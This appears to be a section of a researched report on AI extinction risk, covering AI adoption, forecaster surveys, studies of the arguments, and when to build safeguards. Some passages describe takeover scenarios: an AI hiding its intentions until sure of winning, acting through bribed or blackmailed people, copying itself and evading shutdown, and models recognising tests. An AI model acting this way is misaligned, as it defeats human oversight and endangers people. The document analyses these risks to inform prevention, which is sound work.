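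An AI acting openly through a willing company or government could therefore expect all the advantages that the aircraft makers had. If it had to hide, the only ones it would have are the use of existing equipment and whatever money it could get. That is a strong reason to doubt that a secret build-up could match wartime speeds, but it doesn't apply to a build-up with public support.

### AI in offices and on the streets

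AI has so far spread widely but not deeply. A quarter of American businesses use it, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), and more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do. In the third quarter of 2026, 53% of American employees told Gallup they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 37% of companies reported some effect on operating profit, a share no higher than before.

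ChatGPT reached the public in November 2022, so AI has spread to a quarter of businesses in four years, which is quick compared with electricity. The comparison somewhat overstates AI's adoption, because a business counts as a user however little it uses AI. The flat profit figure looks more like the results at factories that replaced a steam engine with an electric motor and changed nothing else. It is evidence that companies have not yet reorganised around AI, as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's theory of diffusion predicts. It has little bearing on what an AI could do with the access companies have already given it.

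Machines that move around in public have spread more slowly. In the debate between Cotra and Lee, Lee describes visiting George Mason University six years earlier to see Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that brought people lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but the robots are still not everywhere. Lee is not sure exactly why, but he doubts that the hardware needed a breakthrough and suspects a combination of thin profits and the need for repairs and human help.

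Waymo's driverless cars have done better. They give more than half a million rides a week, about five times as many as in August 2024, which means ridership has doubled roughly once a year. Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers. Yet on 11 November 2026 California barred the cars from freeways, after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country, as Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports. The project began at Google in 2009. Lee recalls that about ten years ago the software already handled 99% of situations correctly, and that nobody could predict how long the rest would take.

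Humanoid robots have had the most optimistic timetables. In January 2025 Elon Musk said that Tesla's internal plan was to build about 10,000 Optimus robots that year, and that he expected at least several thousand. A year later he told investors that Optimus was still in research and development and was doing no significant work in Tesla's factories. By then other companies, mostly Chinese, had begun to ship humanoids in the thousands, so Tesla's missed schedule is weak evidence about the whole industry.

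People have also begun to resist data centres. On 3 November 2026 American voters sided against them in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in ten states, by CNBC's count. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Toby Walsh predicted similar resistance to anyone who tried to cover the planet in paper clip factories. But a local vote moves a data centre more often than it prevents one, and developers can look for a town or a country that wants the money. The voters' reasons included electricity bills, water and air pollution, and not every potentially dangerous project would raise those concerns.

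### If AI did the planning and the work

People planned and managed everything in the table, and they needed time to learn their jobs and to rest. The durations show how fast people have typically worked. The shortest ones prove only that something can be done at least that fast, so finishing something in 122 days doesn't mean that 60 would be impossible.

How much time an AI could save depends on what causes the delays. At Willow Run, planning and learning took much of the time. Ford's staff turned 7,500 drawings into more than 20,000, designed new tools and taught people who had never built a plane. Later in the war, the main shortage in the aircraft industry was labour. An AI that could redraw a bomber in a day, and run robots that all learned from one robot's mistakes, might have avoided many of these delays. Boeing's workers needed more than 140,000 hours to assemble a B-17 in 1941 and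 fewer than 20,000 in 1944. Such robots might start much nearer the lower figure. They would still have needed machine tools, whose annual output had to rise fiftyfold during the war.

Moderna's scientists settled the design of their Covid vaccine within days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, so faster thinking could have saved hardly any time there. The company spent the rest of the year making doses, giving them to tens of thousands of volunteers and waiting to see who fell ill. An AI might have shortened this work with better laboratory models or by predicting side effects, but no vaccine developer has yet shown that a prediction can replace a large trial.

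Electrification falls somewhere between the two. An AI in 1890 might have seen that each machine should have its own motor, which engineers took thirty years to discover, but the owners of working steam engines would still have had little reason to scrap them.

If AI planning speeds up heavy construction, the effect may first be measurable in data centres, because the companies that pay for the largest sites also have the best AI. Satellite images should then show new sites going from bare ground to full power in less and less time. The fastest build so far seems to owe its speed more to the use of an empty factory and gas turbines than to AI planning.

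## Surveys, forecasts and studies of the disagreement

Nobody can measure the chance that AI will kill everyone, so the percentages in public debate come from people's judgement. They range from less than one in ten million to 70% or more. Some of that spread is real disagreement, but some comes from asking different people about different outcomes over different periods.

### What AI researchers said

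The best-known figures come from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes one survey question, which asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among the 1,321 people who answered it, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The mean is higher because some researchers gave much higher probabilities. If half the answers were 5% or lower, the other half must have averaged at least 27%.

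The question combines extinction with takeover and has no deadline, so the answers don't show how quickly respondents expect either outcome. A researcher who expects AI to take over gradually over two centuries and one who fears that everyone will die in 2030 could both answer 20%.

The answers also depend heavily on the sample. Audience members at a public event on the subject at Harvard University answered a slightly different version of the question before the event, and their average was 50.5%. People who choose to attend such an event are presumably more worried than most. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models the question. Their answer is not independent evidence, because the models learned from text by people who were already arguing about it.

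The format in which people give their estimates can matter even more. In a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X".

The survey of AI researchers asked separately about dates. Sarma and colleagues report a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour. The survey told people to think about when machines *could* do the work, not when employers would adopt them, although Sarma and colleagues explain the later milestone as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. Since a job is a collection of tasks, the two dates ought to be close, so the 69-year gap is better evidence that wording changes answers than that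 diffusion is slow. Both dates were also much earlier than in a survey the year before, by 13 and 48 years respectively.

### Forecasters who argued for eight weeks

The Forecasting Research Institute has also tried to get people who disagree to persuade each other. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a contest that ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts on particular risks, and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting events such as elections and wars. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, and neither group persuaded the other much.

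In April and May 2023 the institute brought together eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters, to find out why they disagreed. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* that the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project over eight weeks, and the typical worried participant spent 31. The worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many of those who changed their estimates did not attribute the change to the other side's arguments.

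An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, fewer than a million people were alive or the world economy was smaller than $1 trillion a year. A takeover that left people numerous and prosperous would not count.

The worried group and the sceptics could summarise each other's arguments well, so their disagreement was not simply a misunderstanding. They also agreed about much of AI's progress. Both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force that determines the future. The worried group's median date was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, with three sceptics answering "never".

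The sceptics' reasons for the extra four centuries closely resemble the infrastructure argument. They thought some important tasks would still need people, as with self-driving cars, and that machines would acquire physical skills later than mental ones. They also expected firms to adopt AI slowly, and one said it would "take a long time to try to kill all the humans". The worried participants replied that an AI would not need robots because it could act through people it had bribed or blackmailed.

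Rosenberg and colleagues trace some of the disagreement to different starting points. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. That precedent is discouraging, but the extinctions took centuries or millennia.

The gap also shrinks over a longer period. The institute asked for the chance that AI would cause at least one of several bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in well-being. These are the medians.

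| When it happens | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the columns do not add up to exactly 100%. Over a thousand years, the sceptics were nearly as pessimistic as the worried group, but they expected the trouble to come later and to be less complete. The median estimate of the chance that AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100 was 12% in the worried group and 0.02% among the sceptics.

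Most participants did not expect evidence about robots and economic growth to bring the groups together. The worried group's median estimate of the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2070 was 43%, and the sceptics' was 2%. Ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four saw no effect. Some reasoned that an economy could grow that fast only if people had learned to control very powerful AI. One sceptic was 75% confident that a robot would be able to build a complicated model car from written instructions by 2030, but would not have changed their estimate of the risk if this happened.

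The most useful question the participants found was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance, but would have raised their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% if it happened. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face involved some related behaviour, but an evaluator would have to find all three abilities for the answer to be yes.

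Other experts' opinions made much less difference to the sceptics. The institute asked participants what they would do if at least three of five named safety researchers, among them Nate Soares and Paul Christiano, halved their estimates by 2030. The median worried participant's estimate would have dropped from 25% to 6%, while seven of the nine sceptics who answered would not have changed theirs. An alarming statement from Christiano is therefore likely to have most effect on people who already think as he does.

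In a newer survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a panel answered questions in May and June 2026 about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Neither figure is an estimate of extinction, since such a catastrophe could leave more than seven billion people alive. The rapid scenario also assumes AI that can match or beat the best humans at both physical and mental work, so the survey does not show how dangerous the experts think a brilliant AI without capable robots would be.

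Superforecasters are slightly more pessimistic than the experts about smaller disasters. They give a 70% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, while the experts give 62%. The causes forecasters mentioned most often were errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks.

### Hinton, Christiano and Erdil in 2026

In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton told BBC Newsnight that a 10% risk of human extinction from AI over the next ten years "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", according to *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (International Business Times Australia, 2026). Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is for the same outcome and period. But Hinton's wording is weaker than a forecast, because a person could also find 5% or 20% reasonable. He added that nobody knows how to estimate the risk. A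 year earlier, *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025) gave his figure as 10% to 20% within three decades. Three of the five experts in that article said AI does not pose an existential risk.

BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, said in Toronto in November that "there is a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that by takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens in the world, and that trying to stop them would be like one person trying to stop the US army. It also reports that in September he had put the probability of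 a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three.

"High risk" therefore need not mean "probable". Christiano had become more worried since September, however. He had then put the chance that AI progress would keep accelerating at 50%, and now put it at about two thirds. In Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he puts the chance of takeover at roughly 50% if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can, though he hopes they will do better.

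In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November, the AI researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. He put the chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%.

*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives two higher figures, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI.

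| Person | Outcome | Judgement | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | Extinction | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" | Ten years |
| Christiano, September | Catastrophic loss of control | 15% | Three years |
| Christiano, November | Takeover | "High risk" | Three years |
| Erdil | Full automation | 50% | By 2040 |
| Irving | Extinction | About 50% | None given |
| Williams | Extinction | 70%, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | Three years |

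Christiano's 15% is the chance of losing control to AI within three years, while Hinton's 10% is the chance of everyone dying within ten. If Christiano's figure is right, and q is the chance that such a loss of control kills everyone within Hinton's ten years, then takeovers in the next three years contribute 0.15 × q to the chance of extinction. That reaches 10% only if q is two thirds. Someone who thinks machines will need power station workers for decades could accept Christiano's 15% and still put q close to zero.

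Press reports mix up outcomes in the same way. International Business Times Australia lists Hinton's and Hubinger's estimates beside Dario Amodei's range for a civilisational catastrophe and calls them "different numbers on the same claim".

Erdil's date is a forecast about machines replacing human labour, not an estimate of danger, and it is compatible with any of the extinction figures. It is much closer to Ajeya Cotra's ten years for self-sufficient AI than to Timothy B. Lee's fifty.

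A single percentage also doesn't show how little the forecaster knows. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a die. Suppose one face has a star, two are blank, and you have not seen the other three. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six and could be as high as four in six. CSET recommends reporting both ends of such a range, because uncertainty about AI risk comes mostly from ignorance rather than chance. The range for extinction would be very wide, because most of what determines the risk is unknown.

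### How well forecasters have done

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions about AI, including his own, with what happened. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI researchers and other experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but reading their "six months" as six to eighteen months would have given good forecasts.

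| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
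| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |
| Large effects on the economy and employment | Not yet (most forecasters) | Not yet |

The infrastructure side would have predicted the last row. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania separates the prediction that AI will get much better very fast from the prediction that it will transform the world. He thinks the first has clearly come true, and that this makes the lack of disruption more puzzling.

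Results from the 2022 tournament fit the same pattern. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament* reports that superforecasters had put the chances of the scores language models reached on three tests at only 9%, 7% and 20%, while experts had put them at 21%, 25% and 44%. The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions that had come due by mid-2025, which also covered subjects such as climate technology.

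Forecasters have adjusted since, though not always enough. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a survey that began on 20 April 2026. The median expert expected AI to manage 3.4-hour tasks with 80% success by the end of the year, but according to Todd, AI had passed three hours that month. By then, superforecasters had come to expect faster progress than experts on one related question, predicting that AI would manage eight-hour tasks in 2028, while experts predicted 2030.

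The superforecasters' errors are a good reason to expect superhuman AI sooner than they did, but don't show that their extinction forecasts are wrong too. In the paired exercise, the sceptics already thought AI would probably surpass people at most mental work this century. They disagreed with the worried group mainly about what would happen after that, which no benchmark measures.

Several accurate forecasts about benchmarks also shouldn't be counted as separate successes. Mathematics scores, programming scores and time horizons all rose partly because the same AI models improved, so a person who correctly guessed in 2024 that progress would speed up could have got all of them right with that one guess. Revenue provides some additional evidence, since customers have to decide to pay, but people can buy access to software without anyone building a robot. The supply of precision gears and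 the reliability of mechanical hands depend on different causes from those behind benchmark scores and software sales.

In 2016 Hinton predicted that computers would replace radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, within about five years. In a June 2026 interview quoted in Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), he said he was wrong because cheaper readings led hospitals to do more scans, and because he had based his idea of the job on a former student who only read scans and never talked to patients. He estimated that about a hundred AI systems for interpreting scans now have federal approval, so he was largely right about the technology, though it has not replaced radiologists.

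Townhall, a conservative site that opposes heavy regulation, takes this as a reason to distrust alarming forecasts in general. It is a better reason to distrust forecasts of how quickly a whole industry will change, because radiology has little bearing on whether an uncontrolled AI could release a virus.

Forecasts of extinction are also hard to test against experience, because nobody would be left to check them if extinction happened, and survival can be weak evidence for one forecast over another. Suppose one person gives extinction a 10% chance in the next decade and another gives it 0.1%. Both expect the decade to pass safely, so if it does, somebody who had found the two forecasts equally credible should favour the lower one by only about 53% to 47%.

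### Studies of the arguments

Because the forecasts are so hard to check, some researchers have examined the reasoning behind them. For a literature review, Bareis and colleagues searched two large databases of academic journals in September 2024 and kept 81 peer-reviewed papers from the 233 entries they found. At least two members of the team read each paper. The team reports finding bold claims with little support, including growth models and calculations of catastrophic tipping points. Few papers considered infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies.

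This is a fair criticism of the academic literature. An argument that leaves out the people who run power stations cannot show how quickly an AI could do without those people. But the review missed much of the relevant work, because most of the debate takes place in blogs, books and reports. RAND's feasibility study, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's essay and Cotra's forecasts all appeared after the search, outside ordinary journals. The absence of infrastructure from the 81 papers means that few of these researchers had asked whether it would stop an AI, not that it would.

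*Why They Disagree* uses a group of language models to analyze arguments from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. The models sort each premise into one of five types: definitions, present facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, and values. On existential risk, 82% of the pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions contradicted each other, compared with 37% on jobs. The speakers mostly disagreed about forecasts and causes, and seldom about present facts.

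The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy agree that human extinction is unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but they disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects new defences to appear, as they have after earlier breakthroughs, and thinks knowledge will spread too fast for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Yampolskiy replies that there is no second chance after an existential failure, and that permanent safety would require extremely complex software to run without a bug for a century or more.

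Speakers left at least one premise unstated in 76% of their arguments. They stated over 90% of their factual claims openly but left about a third of their causal claims implicit. These implicit claims are likely to include physical steps. For example, someone can say that a superintelligence would want the Earth's resources, and that people would therefore die, without mentioning how it would get its first thousand robots. However, the language models inferred the missing premises, and two people checked the results for only thirty speakers. Podcast guests may also argue more carefully in print.

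In the study, pessimistic conclusions rested on an average of 5.85 premises and optimistic ones on 5.47, so the sceptics' complaint that the case for danger needs too many steps seems to apply almost as much to the case for optimism. If every premise were necessary and had an independent 90% chance of being true, the typical pessimistic argument would hold with a probability of 54% and the typical optimistic one with 56%. Real premises are not independent, however, and some arguments offer several routes to the same conclusion.

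Timothy Gowers, a mathematician and Fields medallist, has tried to work through the arguments as an outsider. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) explains that his friend and fellow medallist Jacob Tsimerman had given up mathematical research to work on AI safety and asked him to join an advisory panel. Gowers agreed because he did not know how worried he ought to be. He admits that he had avoided the subject, partly for fear that he would feel obliged to act. His avoidance is a reason to be careful with the opinions of clever people who have not looked into the question, although people who make a career of studying the danger have their own reasons to find it convincing.

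Gowers's most useful idea is that the arguments come in layers. The bottom layer contains the objections people think of immediately, the next contains the usual replies, and the one after that contains replies to those. In January 2025 he argued to Eliezer Yudkowsky that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill anyone. He now places most of what he said then in the bottom layer. He does not claim originality or try to persuade readers of a particular probability.

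The dispute about infrastructure has the same layered structure. In the bottom layer, some people object that a computer has no hands, and the usual reply is that an AI could hire people. In the next layer, people argue about how many workers the AI would need and for how long. The supply-chain count that Cotra has called for would help more with that question than another survey would.

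## What each view implies for urgency

People who agree on how an AI might kill everyone, and on how likely that is, can still disagree about when to start preventing it. When to start depends on two intervals. *Lead time* is how long it takes to put a safeguard in place once work begins. *Warning time* is the time between a danger signal that decision-makers accept and the point of no return. Waiting for a clear signal works only if warning time is at least as long as lead time.

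### Lead time and warning time

Urgency depends on how long people have to prepare before it is too late, and hardly at all on how fast they would die. In the hypothetical quiet build-up, people lose control fifteen years before they die. If they started a safeguard when they lost control and took six years to finish it, it would be ready nine years before the first death but still six years too late to keep control. By contrast, people could have plenty of time to prepare for a plague that kills within months, if the danger had been obvious for a decade.

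*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines urgency by the harm already occurring, the speed at which it spreads and the time left to intervene. The last is close to warning time. But present harm is a poor guide to extinction risk, because an AI that hid its intentions might hurt nobody until it was sure of winning. The publication also calls for safeguards before deployment for any advance that could lead to superintelligence.

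Warning time can be much shorter than the time between the first signs of a problem and the point of no return. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a sequence in which people detect a problem, understand it, decide what to do and then intervene. If the first signs appear three years before the point of no return and people argue for two years about what they mean, one year of warning is left. Some signs never reach the people who decide. LawAI warns in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that AI companies may not have to report some incidents under European law, and cites two from May and June 2026 that came to light only later. Sienicki and Sienicki add that some safeguards avoid the problem, such as an automatic limit that can cut off a system before anyone understands what has gone wrong.

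*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a smaller disaster might not prompt people to act in time, though many expect it would. In its model of a race between AI developers, a disaster hurts the leader and the follower equally, so fear of a disaster does not change the advantage of being first. A developer that thinks its own system is safer than its rival's may even speed up after a scare. The model assumes that the winner takes nearly everything, and the paper allows that a severe enough shock could lead governments to change the rules, for instance by making developers pay for the damage. The break-in at Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, a small test of how governments respond, prompted several bills in Congress, but none had become law by early December.

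Slow institutions may delay the danger, since an AI that needs permits, customers and new factories has to wait for them. But they also lengthen the lead time of every safeguard that needs a law, a budget or a treaty. If slow government adds two years to the warning time and four to the lead time, people have two years less to spare.

Slow institutions may well delay safeguards more than they delay a hostile AI, because a hostile AI can sometimes bypass institutions and safeguards usually can't. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a May 2026 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that an attacker does not have to wait while organisations slowly adopt AI. *Radical Optionality* argues that governments will need years to build the expertise to oversee very powerful AI, so they cannot wait until such AI exists to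 start.

### A worked example

Suppose that safeguards take six years to put in place, and that there is a 20% chance of one year of warning and an 80% chance of fifteen years. All the numbers in this example are illustrative.

If the warning turns out to be long, people can wait for the signal, spend six years on safeguards and finish with nine years to spare. Starting now gains them nothing. If the warning is short, safeguards that they begin after the signal arrive five years too late. Suppose that in this case, safeguards already in place would cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 5%. Starting now then removes

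20% × 5 percentage points = 1 percentage point

of risk. Among 8.3 billion people, that is about 83 million expected deaths, meaning the number who would die in an extinction multiplied by the reduction in its probability. If the chance of a short warning is only 1%, starting now removes 0.05 points, or about 4 million expected deaths. Gowers does a similar sum when he explains why mathematicians might work on AI safety: cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1% saves more than eight million lives in expectation.

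The result depends on lead time as much as on the chance of a short warning. The table assumes that safeguards finished in time would do the same good in either case.

| Lead time | Chance of a one-year warning | Risk removed by starting now | Expected deaths avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 20% | None | None |
| 6 years | 1% | 0.05 points | About 4 million |
| 6 years | 20% | 1 point | 83 million |
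| 16 years | 20% | 5 points | 415 million |

Someone confident that the danger will develop slowly still has a reason to start now if safeguards take sixteen years, because even a fifteen-year warning would come too late. If safeguards take one year, waiting does no harm. In this example, anything that shortens the lead time from six years to one, such as drafting the law and training inspectors in advance, is therefore as valuable as the safeguards themselves.

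Narayanan and Kapoor object to using such numbers for policy at all. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that car insurers have past accidents to work from and poker players have exact odds, but nobody has anything similar for AI risk. Changing one guess from 20% to 1% does change the answer twentyfold. But a government that refuses to guess still has to decide whether to start now or wait, and if it waits, it is relying on a long warning.

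### What acting early costs

The example counts only the benefits of safeguards. Their greatest harm may be to delay the good that AI could do. Nick Bostrom's working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers timing from the point of view of people now alive, many of whom will die of diseases that a superintelligence might cure. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence could prevent half of those deaths, a delay of two years and nine months would result in about 83 million preventable deaths, equal to the 83 million lives that the safeguards save. This matters a great deal for a halt, but much less for incident reports or laboratory inspections, which need not delay anything by years. The calculation also leaves out the future generations who would never be born if humans went extinct.

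Delay can also increase other dangers. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that superintelligence might protect people from engineered diseases or nanotechnology, so waiting for it leaves them exposed for longer. If those dangers pose a combined 0.2% risk of extinction each year and superintelligence would remove them, a five-year delay cancels the one-percentage-point gain.

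Another risk is that effort goes to the wrong danger. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, written in February 2026, takes AI that improves AI very seriously and notes that no security or testing standards govern it. But it opposes imposing any for now because it doubts that policymakers could design good ones. Bad rules can be hard to remove, and a company that spends its safety budget on meeting them has less left for problems the rules missed.

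Finally, safeguards can concentrate power. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that asks AI companies to give the government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before wider release. Companies can refuse, but the order also gives officials a say in which outside partners get early access. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* cites Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, who fears officials could use such a role against companies they are quarrelling with. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk during a dispute over how the military could use its models.

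Sarma and colleagues argue that preparing too late would do far more harm than preparing too early. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, companies may deploy dangerous systems without safeguards. If it arrives in 2050, a government that prepared in the 2020s will only have trained experts and set up monitoring early, and both will have been useful anyway. This argument is convincing for experts and monitoring but not for a halt to AI development, which in the second case could deprive people of more than twenty years of better medicine.

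### The case for waiting

Toby Ord's 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* explains why some work is better done later. Ord argues that people are nearsighted about the future. Someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer may find out afterwards that AI was not the main danger, that regulation mattered more, or that companies would have done the same work anyway. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done at the time had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

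Other work is worth more if people do it early. Ord's examples are finding out whether the whole effort is heading in the wrong direction, acquiring skills, and recruiting, where one hour might lead to a hundred hours of work in later years. He also mentions "serial depth", meaning that some research has to be done in order, just as builders have to finish one storey of a skyscraper before they start the next. He was least certain about this effect, but it matters for lead time. A government has to pass a law before it can hire inspectors to enforce it, and the inspectors need training before they can start, so doubling the budget would not halve the wait.

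In 2014, Ord recommended spending "the next decade" mostly on general preparation and leaving more of the specific research for later. That decade ended in 2024. At the time of his recommendation, surveys of experts put human-level AI 25 to 35 years away. His 2026 essay *Broad Timelines* gives his median date for transformative AI as 2038, with an 80% range from three years to a hundred. By his own reasoning, much of the work that was premature in 2014 no longer is.

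But he does not want everyone to prepare only for the next three years. If AI takes longer, projects that grow slowly can do enormous good. He recalls that ten years ago he did not know what Allan Dafoe meant by "AI governance", the field Dafoe was trying to found. Hundreds of people now work in it.

Ord compares a minister who picks a convenient date to the mayor of a town beside a volcano. The mayor hears that there is a 20% chance of an eruption next year and carries on as if there will be none, because the experts also find that outcome credible. Ord writes that people can't wait until the experts agree either, because the uncertainty will probably last until the events happen.

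Narayanan and Kapoor are more hopeful about resolving it. They compare the risk from AI with bad goals to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but further measurements soon showed that the risk was close to zero. Research might show the same about AI. But the asteroid was an unusually easy case, because it followed a known path, could not hide from telescopes, and would not have hit for seven years.

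A company that plans a single pause faces a smaller version of the same choice. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a developer that has a twelve-month lead over its rivals and can spend it on safety research. Pausing later has two possible advantages: better AI may make the research more productive, and the findings have less time to go out of date. But the AI systems that the company runs before the pause lack the extra protection, and the pause may be more dangerous if it begins when the company already has a very capable system. In the paper's model, waiting is better only if later research is more productive and the early findings would have gone out of date.

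*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that some of the hardest problems will come too early for a developer to leave them to a superintelligence. For example, people could use a moderately capable AI to seize a country before anyone had a superintelligence that might help stop them. Once they controlled the superintelligence, nobody else could ask it to undo the coup.

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, thinks a mature science of AI risk could easily take decades. He suggests that companies begin before then by making if-then commitments, which are promises to add certain protections or stop if a model shows a certain dangerous ability. Early versions will be vague and badly justified, and companies should revise them as they revise their products. This approach shortens lead time a good deal, but it depends on noticing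 the dangerous ability, which is getting harder as models learn to recognise tests.

### A halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want the world to stop building towards superintelligence because there may be very little warning, or none that people would recognise. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, part of their book's online supplement, they reject the idea of starting with familiar problems such as deepfakes and working up to superintelligence over many years. They argue that there is probably no time for that, and that a good answer to deepfakes would not stop anyone from building a superintelligence. Company leaders say AI could outperform human AI researchers within one to four years. Yudkowsky and Soares hope this is wrong but do not know that it is.

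*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes what a halt would involve. It sets the limit well below the point where danger is likely, because nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear. Governments would have to act before anyone trained a dangerous system, since afterwards they would need to control every computer that could run it. They would also have to restrict chips and some AI research, because progress in either could make up for a freeze in the other. According to the paper, even a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, though perhaps not enough.

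A halt probably has the longest lead time of any safeguard, which is its biggest difficulty. Rival countries would have to agree to it and then check on each other. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took until 23 years after Hiroshima to open for signature. If warning time is as short as Yudkowsky and Soares fear, their remedy may arrive too late. They could answer that this is a reason to begin at once. According to the draft agreement, delay also lets AI chips spread to more places, which makes them harder to track.

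Enforcement is also harder for AI than for nuclear weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a bomb needs enriched uranium, while the main techniques for building AI are widely known and training gets cheaper every year. A country that cheated could gain a lead over those that obeyed. Mark and Scher (2025) find in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* that model licensing and the classification of AI research could both be challenged in US courts under the First Amendment and other parts of the Constitution.

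### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor would instead make society better at absorbing harm. They sort their proposals into four groups and call three of them "no regret", because those would help whatever AI turns out to be. The proposals in those three include protecting the free press, hiring more technical experts into government, funding research on risks, and building early-warning systems. The fourth group includes releasing open models, which anyone can download and run, and having several regulators instead of one. They admit that these measures could make a superintelligence harder to control, and would pursue them cautiously and be ready to change course.

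They think restricting access to AI would achieve little, because open models are only months behind the best closed ones and a defence that relies on one barrier fails completely once somebody gets past it. They recall that the American government tried to restrict encryption software by controlling exports and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer. It later gave up most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

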